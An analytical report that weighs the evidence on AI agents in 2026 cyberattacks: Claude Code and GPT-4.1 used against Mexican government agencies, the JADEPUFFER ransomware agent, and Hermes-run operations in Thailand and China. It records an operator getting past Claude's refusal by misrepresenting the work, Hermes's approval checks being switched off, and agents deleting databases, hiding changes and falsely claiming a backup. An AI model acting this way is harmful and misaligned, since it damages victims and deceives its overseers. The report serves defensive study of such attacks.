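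Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the files while searching the internet for traces of recent attacks. It announced the case in late February 2026 and published a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, on April 10. According to Gambit, one operator broke into nine government organizations between late December and mid-February, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and four state governments. Gambit's researchers don't believe the attacker had ties to a foreign government, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

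Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the campaign to a small group instead. The logs may not show how many people were involved, because several could have shared one account. But they contain 1,088 prompts over roughly 50 days, or about 22 a day, which one person could easily type.

The operator mainly wanted to steal identities. At the tax authority, Claude built a service that looked up taxpayers in the live systems, and a script that filled in fake tax certificates with the results. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026) notes that the operator couldn't forge the certificates' digital seal, so a proper check would have exposed the fakes. Gambit said in February that it didn't yet know what, if anything, the operator had done with the stolen identities.

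### How the operator divided the work between two models

SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, dates the preparations to November 2025. The operator set up a project in Claude Code, wrote prompts in advance and approved certain kinds of command. The tax authority was the first major target. Claude refused at first, objecting that honest security testers don't need to delete logs, but the operator got it to cooperate by misrepresenting the work and giving Claude standing instructions. About 40 minutes after the refusal, the operator's code was running on a live government server.

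Live Science reports that it took those 40 minutes to get past Claude's safeguards. SOCRadar counts the break-in itself within the same 40 minutes, which makes its version a more useful measure of speed. At one point, Claude edited an attack script eight times in seven minutes, which is good evidence that it was reading error messages and reacting to them.

Claude Code then did most of the hands-on work. It wrote attack programs, opened connections into internal networks, searched for passwords and took full control of servers. The recovered files include more than 400 scripts, and the attacker had programs tailored to 20 known software vulnerabilities. Some of the victims' systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Installing updates would have helped more in Mexico than in Taiwan, where the weaknesses were mostly configuration mistakes.

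The other model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, analyzed what the attacker collected. A Python program gathered technical details from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers, such as their settings, running software and stored credentials, and sent them to GPT-4.1, which turned them into 2,597 reports. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that thousands of such reports listed the next internal targets and the credentials to use on them. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the attacker then used GPT-4.1's output to give tasks to new Claude sessions.

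Claude was the only AI agent in these break-ins. A Python program determined what data to send to GPT-4.1, which returned text, so the analysis was automated but not autonomous. GPT-4.1's reports still probably influenced the operator's choices a great deal. Reading all 2,597 at two minutes each would take almost 87 hours, so the operator most likely relied on the model to identify the important servers.

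Gambit found thousands of reports written by GPT-4.1, which the attacker used through OpenAI's programming interface, a way for software to send requests directly to a model. Many accounts say instead that the attacker used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat application. The distinction may explain why OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, even though its model wrote the reports. The company may have been describing explicit requests for help with hacking, while a request to summarize a server's settings looks much like routine system administration.

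### What 4.9 commands per prompt shows

Gambit counted 34 sessions, in which the operator sent 1,088 prompts and the AI executed 5,317 commands, or about 4.9 commands per prompt. The average session had 32 prompts and 156 commands.

The operator therefore typed something about once every five commands, which shows that Claude did more than advise. In the bus company example, the operator typed in a target and gave three approvals. If the agents had run 400 commands in response to those four inputs, the ratio would have been 100 commands per input. The much lower ratio in Mexico suggests that a person spent a good part of each session reading results and asking for the next step.

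But the average could hide long stretches of independent work. If 1,000 of the prompts had each led to a single command, the other 88 would have led to about 49 each. Commands also vary greatly in size. The content of the prompts matters too, since "go on" leaves the agent far more to decide than a page of detailed instructions does.

The operator in Mexico seems to have stepped in far more often than the operators in the GTG-1002 campaign, who left Claude to work for hours between reviews. Yet the same counts can make the operation in Mexico sound highly autonomous. If each prompt and each command counts as one step, AI performed 83 percent of the steps, within the 80 to 90 percent that Anthropic reported for GTG-1002.

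Gambit also estimated that Claude Code generated and ran about 75 percent of the remote commands (those that ran on victims' systems). The operator and ready-made tools presumably accounted for the rest. The 5,317 commands may include work on the operator's own machine, such as editing scripts, so applying the percentage to them could give a wrong total.

### What Trend Micro found in the conversations

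The security company Trend Micro had been tracking the same attacker since late 2025 and also found conversations with Claude on an exposed server. Its *Vibe Hacking* describes an operator who kept control of the operation and used the agent mainly as an assistant, supervising its work and interrupting to correct it whenever it went in the wrong direction.

Miranda quotes Gambit's description of the intrusion as "a hybrid, human-directed operation". Dragos, an industrial security company, helped Gambit with part of the investigation. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* calls Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion. Both descriptions can be true, because an assistant can do most of the work and still take direction from someone else.

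The operator also had the agent keep written notes in a separate folder for each victim, so that a new session could read what earlier sessions had done and continue the unfinished tasks. This was a simple solution to the loss of context that often causes offensive agents to fail.

The conversations that Trend Micro read describe break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between December 27 and January 4. If they cover mostly those nine days, they provide little evidence of how closely the operator supervised Claude over the next six weeks, because the operator might have come to trust Claude and watched it less.

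Check Point Research reports some steps that the operator hadn't asked for. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude copied a protected password file and altered timestamps to hide changes. These steps matched standing instructions that the operator had loaded earlier, so a person had supplied the methods, but Claude apparently decided when to use them.

Trend Micro also saw some intrusions fail when victims had configured their networks well and the agent couldn't find a route for lateral movement. It reported this about both this attacker and a separate one who targeted Brazilian financial companies, so it's unclear how many of the failures were in Mexico.

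Trend Micro did its own analysis, but it may have found the same files as Gambit, so its evidence may not be independent. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own records, and both confirmed that they had banned the accounts involved. That strongly supports the basic story, though neither company published its own count of prompts or commands.

Gambit, like Dream, stood to gain commercially from the attention. It announced the breach and $61 million in funding on the day it first introduced itself to the public. That commercial interest is least reason to doubt what the logs show about the use of Claude, because Anthropic could have contradicted it. There is more reason for caution about the total number of stolen records.

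### The attempt on Monterrey's water utility

Dragos analyzed the intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, studying more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and then asked Claude to survey it broadly.

During the survey, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway. Such gateways pass data between office computers and plant equipment, and staff can use them to monitor and control that equipment. The operator had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and hadn't told Claude to look for them. Claude still identified the gateway as a valuable target and found that a single password protected its login page.

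Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords, some factory defaults and others based on the utility. It tried them in a large automated attack on the login page, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the systems that control the water supply.

This is probably the case's best evidence that Claude could choose a target within a network. It is weaker evidence of expertise, since a model can look up what a named product does as easily as a person can. Dragos says that current models bring no new abilities for attacking industrial systems, but that they make such systems easier to notice for attackers who are already inside an office network and wouldn't otherwise have recognized them.

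It is also unclear whether Claude began the password attack on its own. Dragos writes that Claude "independently" assessed the gateway, but doesn't say whether the operator read that assessment and told it to continue. The operator had plenty of opportunity to do so, sending an average of one prompt for every five commands.

The utility did lose some data. SOCRadar lists 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 suppliers' bids. It says the attacker tried several ways of moving further into the network but failed, and it credits precautions such as up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords. In Taiwan, the agents are known only to have scanned the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies, so the attempt on the utility went further.

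### Which agencies, and how many records

The table combines SOCRadar's list of losses with the responses that Claims Journal and SC Media reported.

| Organization | What the attacker reportedly took or reached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records | No immediate comment, then a dismissal, according to SC Media |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
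| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property owner records | No immediate comment |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had found no breach |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts | No immediate comment |
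| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 suppliers' bids | No immediate comment |
| Tamaulipas state government | The system that manages staff accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | An email server | None reported |

The number of victims changed as Gambit's investigation continued. Claims Journal named eight government bodies in February. A few days later, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gave ten government bodies and a financial institution. The technical report has nine, which is the best figure to use because the report gives details for each. Trend Micro's count of six doesn't contradict this, since it covers only nine days. Even so, "nine agencies" is imprecise because it treats a whole state government as one organization, although the attacker reportedly planted hidden software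 in 20 agencies in Jalisco alone.

The record counts are harder to interpret. Paganini writes that the attack exposed about 195 million identities, but Mexico has about 130 million people. A tax database can include companies, people who have died and several entries for one taxpayer, so 195 million records could belong to far fewer living people. Live Science quotes a figure of "295 civil records", almost certainly omitting the word "million". That still would not match the 220 million in SOCRadar's list, unless the larger figure includes records from other agencies.

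The large collections in the table add up to about 488 million records, and Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes, or about 300 bytes per record. That is enough for a name, an identity number and a short address, but not for a scanned document. The totals are therefore possible if the attacker copied mostly plain text or compressed the data. They may also include records that the attacker could look up through the service at the tax authority but never copied. Gambit made this distinction for the electoral institute, where it reported 13,800 records copied and estimated that tens of millions were within reach. In any of these cases, the theft was far larger than the one in Taiwan, where the attackers took about 2,500 personnel records.

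Taiwan's government confirmed an attack within a day of the first reports, but Mexican institutions mostly denied one or stayed silent. Jalisco said that only federal networks had been affected, which is hard to reconcile with the dismissal by the tax authority, a federal body. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but these intrusions began only in the last days of that month, so the statement may well have concerned something else.

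The electoral institute said it hadn't identified a breach, but it could have missed one. Check Point Research says that every operation it reviewed was discovered through attackers' mistakes or model providers' monitoring, never through the victims' own defenses. The institute and Jalisco also responded before Gambit published its technical report. The evidence for a breach is strongest for the tax authority, where the files include analyses of 305 internal servers. It is weaker for the electoral institute, because many other organizations in Mexico hold copies of voter cards, which people use as everyday identification.

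Similar attacks continued in Mexico after the accounts were banned. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes intrusions between April and June 2026 that affected a transportation organization, federal ministries and municipal water utilities. Those attackers ran their own chat interface, which let them use several models. Nobody has established whether the same operator was involved.

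### The five answers

The operator set the overall goal and the first target, but Claude helped find others. Simpson said the operator kept asking Claude where else such identities might be stored. Simpson took this as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. In Monterrey, Claude also picked out the industrial gateway without being asked to look for one.

The operator and the models both chose next steps. The operator gave frequent instructions, Claude worked out how to carry them out, and GPT-4.1 recommended servers and credentials in its reports. The operator's technical knowledge seems to have been uneven. Miranda quotes a request to "Make a Python or something like that", which left almost all of the design to Claude.

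There is no sign of formal approval points like those in the GTG-1002 campaign. The operator had approved some kinds of commands in advance and controlled the rest of the work by typing the next prompt or interrupting. The break-ins fall between L2 and L3 on the scale in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, and are probably closer to L2 than GTG-1002 is.

Claude Code ran about three quarters of the commands on victims' systems.

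Claude corrected many of its own technical errors. For example, it rewrote the attack script eight times in seven minutes. The operator corrected Claude when it pursued the wrong thing.

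## JADEPUFFER, the extortion attack Sysdig attributed to an AI agent

On July 1, 2026, the day the Taiwan operation began, the cloud security company Sysdig reported an extortion attack. Sysdig had recorded the code that the attacker sent to a server and inferred from it that an AI agent was doing the work. It had no conversations between an operator and the AI, unlike the investigators in Mexico, who could read what the operator had typed to Claude.

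Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, described the attack in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) as "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". JADEPUFFER is his team's name for the operator. Jacob Klein of Anthropic had already used "end-to-end" for the extortion campaign of 2025, and headlines applied it to the Taiwan operation six weeks after Clark's claim. The headline of The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) added that there had been "no human at the keyboard".

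Clark described a larger human role in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, saying that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. An attack that a person sets up can still be end-to-end, but nobody knows how this agent got the password to its main target, so it may not have carried out every stage.

### From an AI-workflow server to a production database

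The attacker got in through a server running Langflow, a free tool for building applications around language models. The server was open to the internet and had a flaw that lets outsiders run code without logging in. The US government's cybersecurity agency had listed that flaw in May 2025 as one attackers were already using.

The agent searched the server for database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and access keys to AI and cloud services. It copied Langflow's database and scanned the internal network. It opened a file store that still had its default password and picked out files whose names suggested they held credentials. It set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

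The main target was a separate server, also exposed to the internet. It ran a production database (one in daily use) and Nacos, a program that stores the settings other programs need to find each other. The agent logged in to the database as its administrator, then attacked Nacos in several ways at once, using a flaw from 2021 and a default signing key that has been public since 2020. It also spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the machine running it, apparently without success.

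Finally, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in a new table. It then deleted whole databases. The number 1,342 appears in a revised ransom note the agent wrote two minutes after the first, so it is probably the agent's own count. It is likely right, because counting rows in a table is easy, but Clark doesn't name the victim or mention any confirmation from it.

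### Whether the first server was a decoy

Several details suggest that Sysdig ran the Langflow server as a decoy, though Clark never says whether it did. He writes that the agent saved one stolen file "inside the jail", where Sysdig's system logged it as a captured artifact. He also refers to "planted" text that the agent read.

The server was most likely a decoy, which researchers leave open on purpose. The best clue is that the attacker returned to it later in July and got in through the same flaw while Sysdig again recorded the commands. A company that had just learned of a break-in would normally have repaired or disconnected the server. A careless Sysdig customer could have left it open, but that wouldn't explain the planted text.

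If the first server was a decoy, the credentials that the agent stole there were probably bait, and the two servers belonged to different owners. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) describes an agent that broke into a company's systems and worked its way to the central database, but the agent would instead have used the decoy as a base for attacking an unrelated organization over the internet. That wouldn't be lateral movement, although Clark credits the agent with it. He gives no sign that the database server was also a decoy, so the damage there was probably real.

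### Code that explained itself

Clark gives four lines of evidence that a language model drove the attack. The first is that the attacker's programs were full of comments in ordinary English explaining the purpose of each step. One comment introduced a list of "high-ROI databases to drop", meaning those whose deletion was expected to bring the best return. Language models write such comments by default, but people rarely do so in a program they will run once and throw away.

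The comments strongly suggest that a model wrote the programs, but they are weak evidence that an agent ran them. The firewall attacker of early 2026 also had large numbers of AI-written scripts, but seems to have run many commands personally.

A few comments are more informative because they refer to something the attacker had only just learned. In one, the program identifies a database as the largest and adds it to the list for deletion. Nobody could have written that before seeing the victim's databases, so it can't have come from a fixed script, though a person could still have pasted the list into a chatbot and run the reply.

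### The 31-second repair

The timing of the commands is harder to explain that way. After getting into the database, the agent tried to create an administrator account for itself in Nacos, but the account didn't work at first. Clark gives the time of each step.

| Seconds from the start | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Created the account |
| 12 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 24 | Tried a factory-set login and prepared a simpler password |
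| 43 | Deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method |
| 54 | Logged in successfully |

The 31 seconds run from the failed login to the rebuilt account. Systems like Nacos store a scrambled version of each password, and Clark thinks the agent's first attempt at scrambling one had failed and left a blank. The agent's second method avoided that problem. But the agent also changed the password, so the successful login doesn't prove that it had correctly identified why the first login failed.

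The agent sent the repair, a 15-line program, 19 seconds after its previous step. No person could have read the result, worked out a fix and typed it that fast. A script with prepared alternatives could have, but its author would have had to foresee this problem and several others for which the agent made equally specific repairs. When the file store replied in an unexpected format, the agent's next program could read that format. When a server's reply showed that its owner had replaced the factory key, the agent stopped trying to forge logins with the old key. When links between two databases blocked a deletion, the agent switched off the check that enforced those links.

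This is Sysdig's best published evidence. It shows that software was reading results and writing new code in response, which makes an AI agent by far the most likely explanation. It doesn't show that no person was involved. Many coding agents can pause for permission before they run a command, and a person could have approved one within 19 seconds.

The 31 seconds cover only the agent's recovery from one fairly ordinary mistake. The agent spent about eight minutes on a single survey in the same attack, and Clark doesn't say how long the whole attack took. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, drew too much from the number when he told ITPro, in *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, that defenders now have seconds, not hours, between the first sign of an attack and serious damage.

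### The response to planted text

The third line of evidence could be the most convincing. The target contained some ordinary written text, and in several sessions, weeks apart, the attacker responded in a way that made sense only if something had understood it. However, Clark doesn't disclose the text or the response, possibly to keep attackers from learning to avoid the trap.

An ordinary scanner would ignore text planted to influence a language model, but a person could read it and react. Researchers can tell people from agents by also measuring how quickly the response comes. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used both tests on a decoy server. In about three months they recorded more than 8.1 million hacking attempts and found 8 potential AI agents.

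That is about one agent per million attempts. At that rate, a test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million would produce as many false alarms as real discoveries. Agents are much more common now, and Sysdig saw the behavior repeatedly, so a false alarm is less likely in this case. But outsiders who don't know what was in the text can't judge whether a person might have reacted to it the same way.

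### The payment address

The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. The address would have appeared many times in a language model's training data, so the model could have reproduced it from there. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and someone moves every deposit out immediately.

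Clark says Sysdig can't tell whether the model made up the payment details from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger, or the operator gave the agent a real address that happens to match the example.

The second explanation seems unlikely because it requires the operator to control the wallet used in the documentation. There are so many possible Bitcoin addresses that a new one would practically never match a published example by chance. A simpler possibility is that the operator copied the example into the agent's instructions, as a placeholder or by mistake. This possibility makes the address the weakest of the four lines of evidence, since a copied address would not show whether a model drove the attack.

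### What Sysdig could not see

Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions or settings. The agent may have come up with the sequence of stealing credentials, encrypting the victim's settings, leaving a note and deleting databases, or the operator may have specified it in advance. The comments in the code can't show which, because a model explains a step in much the same way whether or not someone told it to take that step.

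The underlying model is also unknown. CyberScoop reports evidence that the attacker used several models, then says the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. But Clark lists those keys among the things the agent was trying to steal, so they don't show which model it was running on. ZeroFox, a security company, refers to an agent running on "stolen or rented access to commercial AI models", but Clark raised stolen access only as a possibility.

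The "end-to-end" claim depends most on where the database password came from, which is unknown. Sysdig did not see the agent find it on the Langflow server or anywhere else. CyberScoop concludes that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, and ITPro also says a person found the initial credentials. A person most likely did supply the password, since Clark says a person chose the victim, and that person could have provided it at the same time. However, the agent might have found it in a session Sysdig didn't record. If a person did supply it, the agent did not have to do the hardest part of reaching its main target.

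The agent also wrote in a comment that it had copied the databases to another server before deleting them. Clark found no evidence of copying, and the server's address appears nowhere else in the recorded code. Claude made false reports in the GTG-1002 campaign, so an agent's comment about its own success is poor evidence. If the agent wrongly assumed it had a backup, it would have had less reason to avoid deleting the originals.

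Sysdig sells security software, so it stood to gain from announcing the first attack of its kind. But it published indicators of compromise, which Anthropic had not done for GTG-1002.

### Whether the attacker meant to lose the key

The agent's program encrypted the victim's settings with a random key, which it displayed once and didn't save or send anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't recover the settings even by paying. Insurance Journal describes this as more interesting than the automation.

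Clark's account leaves open the possibility that the key survived in the agent's logs, where the operator could have found it. The agent must have received the output of its programs, because it corrected its errors, and Clark describes another stolen secret appearing on the attacker's terminal. But even with the key, the operator could not have restored the deleted databases without a copy of them.

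The agent probably wrote a working encryption program but overlooked what the criminal would need afterward. An attacker who only wanted to cause damage would not have needed a ransom note, let alone corrected one. A swindler who never planned to return the data would not have needed the key, but would have needed a working payment address. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel took a similar view in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. He blamed the operator for letting the model encrypt a system without securing the key, and compared the behavior to an amateur's.

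Walton's larger complaint was that news reports used the name JADEPUFFER for the agent and overlooked the person directing it. He feared this would lead people to blame the software and believe that it chooses the targets in such attacks.

His description of an unskilled operator partly supports Clark's argument that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware. An amateur apparently did destroy an organization's databases, but had little or no chance of being paid. The case is therefore better evidence for AI making destruction easier than for AI making extortion easier.

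### The second attack

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on July 20, describes a second attack, in which the operator returned through the same Langflow server with better tools. Sysdig's detection rule for the new ransomware is dated July 15, so the attack probably came within two weeks of the first report.

The new program, ENCFORGE, targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the data used to train them. Clark estimates that replacing one such model could cost between $75,000 and $500,000. ENCFORGE also locks each encryption key with a second key, so only the operator can recover it. Its ransom note has no Bitcoin address, and victims must write for payment instructions. Both changes would make sense if the lost key and the odd address had been mistakes, which the operator may have learned about from Sysdig's first report.

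Clark identifies the operator mainly by the contact address in the ransom note, which is the same in both attacks. Anyone could have copied that address from the first report, but an impostor who wanted money would be unlikely to send victims to someone else's mailbox. The second attack also came from the same network address as the first. The same operator therefore probably ran both attacks, and the contact address was probably real and not another invention of the model.

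Clark regards what the agent did in this attack as a harder version of the 31-second repair. The agent tried to download ENCFORGE to the server and found that the file hadn't arrived. In about five and a half minutes, it then wrote seven versions of a program to break out of its container, an isolated compartment for running software, and start the ransomware on the machine underneath.

The speed again suggests an agent, but the repair looks less impressive. Sysdig's researchers later found ENCFORGE on the attacker's server under a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested, which alone may explain why the download failed. The agent's final program was meant to copy the ransomware out of the container, but the agent had just found that it wasn't there. Clark doesn't explain how the file could have got there or report that the agent encrypted anything.

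ZeroFox sees the two attacks as proof that the attackers can improve their tools in a three-week cycle. That may be true, but nobody knows who wrote ENCFORGE or when the operator obtained it. The operator could have had it in June and chosen not to use it. When Clark and a colleague discussed the case in late August in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the producers more cautiously called it "one of the first documented cases" of its kind and mentioned direction by a threat actor.

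### The five answers

A person chose the victim, according to Clark, and probably gave the agent the database server's address and password. The agent seems to have decided which databases on that server to destroy.

The agent chose most of its next steps, although its unseen instructions may have set the order of the main stages. It sent more than 600 separate programs, many of which depended on the results of earlier ones.

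It is unknown whether anyone approved new stages of the attack. Before the encryption began, the agent wrote a marker to show that it had finished its survey and cleaned up. Clark interprets the marker as a signal that the agent was ready to proceed. The signal could equally have been for a coordinating program or for a person waiting to allow the next stage.

An agent framework almost certainly ran the commands, because they came too fast for someone to have typed them.

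The agent corrected its own technical errors, usually within a minute, but nobody corrected the more serious mistakes, the lost key and the doubtful payment address, until the operator returned with ENCFORGE.

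## Two other operations run with the Hermes agent

In late July 2026, before the Taiwan operation became public, researchers described two other operations that used Hermes, one of the two agent frameworks in the Taiwan system. In one, an agent surveyed the internal systems of Thailand's Ministry of Finance. In the other, a lone operator in China had an agent search the internet for vulnerable software. Both operators' files were exposed online, as the Taiwan attackers' were, so investigators could read some of the agents' records.

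### A general assistant

The AI company Nous Research released Hermes in February 2026. Its product page, *The agent that grows with you*, describes Hermes as a personal assistant that runs on the user's server and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. Suggested uses include daily reports, nightly backups and morning briefings.

Hermes has several features that are useful for both office work and intrusions. It keeps a memory between sessions. When it solves a hard problem, it saves instructions, called a skill, and loads them when a similar problem comes up. It can also start sub-agents that work in parallel.

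Nous Research's *Security* documentation describes when Hermes needs the user's approval to run a command. As of November 2026, Hermes compares each command with a list of dangerous ones. If it finds a match, a second model by default assesses the risk and refers uncertain cases to the user. Hermes refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within five minutes. A setting called YOLO mode ("you only live once") turns off these approval requests, although Hermes still refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as erasing a whole disk.

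The list mostly protects the machine Hermes runs on. It covers deleting folders, formatting disks and stopping services, but not scanning someone else's network. Even with the checks on, an agent could survey much of a victim's network without approval, though Hermes would ask for approval before running some of its scripts. These checks apply to single commands, whereas the operator in the GTG-1002 campaign approved whole new stages. At the bus company, Hermes might ask before deleting a folder of old timetables but not before moving from the staff directory to the payroll server.

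### Inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance

Between July 9 and 13, 2026, Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, found three publicly readable folders on a server in Hong Kong. The folders held 585 files, including attack programs, stolen credentials and agent logs. Many scripts contained the names of systems at Thailand's finance ministry. Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko alerted the Thai authorities on July 15 and waited a week before publishing *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*.

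The intrusion may have begun before the Taiwan operation of July 1–4, although the researchers found the files after it. Hunt.io dates the activity to at least mid to late June, based on security certificates from the attacker's servers, the earliest of which appeared on June 26. The intrusion was still in progress when the researchers found the files, according to the news site The Record.

The attacker had placed a web shell on one of the ministry's servers and knew the names and addresses of machines on its internal network. Other signs of access are weaker. The files include login cookies from an administration page, but that page gives every visitor a cookie, whether or not they log in. Hunt.io also couldn't confirm that the attacker had managed to install a web shell on a second internal server.

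The Hong Kong server also offered 62 malicious programs for download, including a previously unknown remote-control program called Hades. Hunt.io describes Hades as "holding access" in its summary, but says in its title only that the attacker had "staged" it, or prepared it for use. The company doesn't report finding Hades on a ministry machine.

### What the unattended agent did

The logs show that the operator ran Hermes in YOLO mode. Hunt.io describes five log files. Two show the agent running a free tool that looks for ways to gain full control of a Linux machine. Two others show it listing programs with special privileges and the contents of a file system. The fifth shows it searching a web folder that held personnel records dating back to 2012 and belonged to the office of the ministry's top civil servant. These files support a narrower claim than Hunt.io's conclusion that the agent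 "largely" drove the attack.

All five files record survey work on systems the attacker could already reach, and none records a break-in. The operator had also told the agent to catalog a folder of documents and given it a version of the Linux tool that checked for newly published weaknesses. Paganini's description of an operator handing over routine work to concentrate on more important decisions fits these logs better than "largely driven".

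The agent may have done more than the five files show. For example, there are several versions of a program for attacking the ministry's data-processing system. An agent correcting its own errors could have produced them, but a human programmer could have too.

Nobody has established how the attacker first got in, which model did the reasoning or whether any data left the ministry. Hunt.io found no evidence of theft, but the files it examined came from the attacker's side, and any stolen documents could have gone to a different server. So no evidence shows that the agent carried out the attack from start to finish.

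### A lone operator's agent searches for a way in

Unit 42 published its report on the other operator on July 30. The operator uses the name knaithe, speaks Chinese and, according to Unit 42, is based in Zhuhai, China. Knaithe instructed Hermes over Telegram, with DeepSeek as the underlying model. The agent exposed the operation when it responded to a Telegram command by starting a file server that shared knaithe's entire home folder with the internet, including access keys, target lists and the agent's logs.

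Unit 42 recovered one session of autonomous hacking, from May 7, 2026, and found no instructions after the initial task. The agent first targeted Langflow, the tool JADEPUFFER's agent had broken in through, but tried a newer flaw. It downloaded a public attack program and found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems. The attack needed a setting or piece of information that the agent couldn't find on its targets, so the agent gave up on Langflow.

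It then looked for a more promising product by comparing how widely people used ten types of software and searching GitHub for recent attack programs, sorted by how many stars users had given them. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, because a flaw in it had the highest possible severity score and the attack program for that flaw had 258 stars.

FOFA listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, contacted roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. One of the three had web forms of the kind the attack needed, three in all, but they all required a login. The agent reread the attack program, identified the login requirement as the problem and scanned more than 50 other systems. None had a suitable public form, and the record ends there.

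This is good evidence that the agent chose its own next steps, since nobody is known to have told it to drop Langflow or pick n8n. It is much weaker evidence of skill, because the agent twice chose a flaw to exploit and only later found that its targets didn't meet the conditions for the attack.

Unit 42 argues that the attacks failed by a narrow margin because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. Whether the margin was narrow depends on how common such settings are. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the Chinese n8n systems, or about 25 in total, was open to the attack. A random sample of 100 systems would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one. In that case, the agent failed mainly because it tried too few systems, but if none was open, trying more would not have helped.

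Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but that estimate of the manual work seems too high. Even at ten minutes each, one person could analyze the 84 Langflow servers and 100 sampled n8n systems in about 31 hours, and a script could do much of that faster. The claim that the session confirms an "end-to-end" capability is also too strong, because the agent never got into a system and so never reached lateral movement or exfiltration.

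### The confirmed break-ins were manual

Knaithe did break into other systems by hand, taking data from three organizations through a flaw in NetScaler, a Citrix remote-access product, and running commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a data analysis tool. These are 14 confirmed successes among more than 460 targets that knaithe or the agent tried to attack. Knaithe also attacked a government body in Malaysia repeatedly over several days, more carefully than the agent had scanned Chinese systems, which it did indiscriminately. Unit 42 found signs of another mass attack, but knaithe had deleted the list of targets, so the number of victims may be higher.

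Other accounts don't clearly separate the agent's work from knaithe's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* opens by saying the operator used language models to compromise systems. Tenable correctly attributes the thefts to manual work but also refers to "manual exploitation following autonomous reconnaissance", which suggests that the agent found the victims. Unit 42 describes the manual attacks as separate and says knaithe found those targets with FOFA and custom scanners.

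AI may have helped knaithe even with the work described as "manual". The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders used for developing attack programs, and Unit 42 noticed a link between those folders and the successful attacks. No Codex conversations survived on the server. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had refused requests that broke its rules and disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Codex could still have helped with programming tasks that looked harmless.

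### Models as interchangeable parts

Knaithe had set up four agent frameworks. Hermes used DeepSeek, while Qwen Code could use any of four Chinese model families. Codex used GPT-5.4, and Claude Code used a Claude Opus model. The operator barely used some of the frameworks. Claude Code's history has only ten entries, all for connection tests and setup.

Nous Research advertises that Hermes users can change model providers with "no code changes". The main technical requirement is that a model can handle at least 64,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 48,000 English words. Most commercial models can, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek.

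A provider that bans an attacker therefore removes only one part of the system. The attacker can connect another model and keep the agent's tools, memory and skills, though the replacement may be less capable or refuse more often. Unit 42 thinks knaithe chose DeepSeek because it had the fewest safety controls. OpenAI's refusals support this, but the surviving Claude Code history contains no attack requests, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have refused one. Price and convenience could also have mattered, since knaithe could reach DeepSeek directly but used a third-party service for GPT and Claude.

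Attackers can also replace the framework. In November 2026, Unit 42 described other intrusions in which attackers used an open-source framework called Cairn against semiconductor, defense and civil society organizations.

Nous Research makes both the Hermes agent and a family of language models called Hermes, so the agent's name can mislead readers about which model an operator used. In knaithe's case, investigators could identify the model as DeepSeek from the operator's settings and logs.

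### What a shared framework proves

Hermes is too popular for its use to identify an attacker. By July 2026, more than 140,000 GitHub users had starred it. Hunt.io found about 5,900 events involving exposed Hermes control panels in a month, and its search for exposed agent results returned 575 entries. Neither number is a count of attackers, because one panel can produce many events, the second search listed each file separately, and some of the panels probably belong to people who use Hermes only for harmless tasks such as morning briefings.

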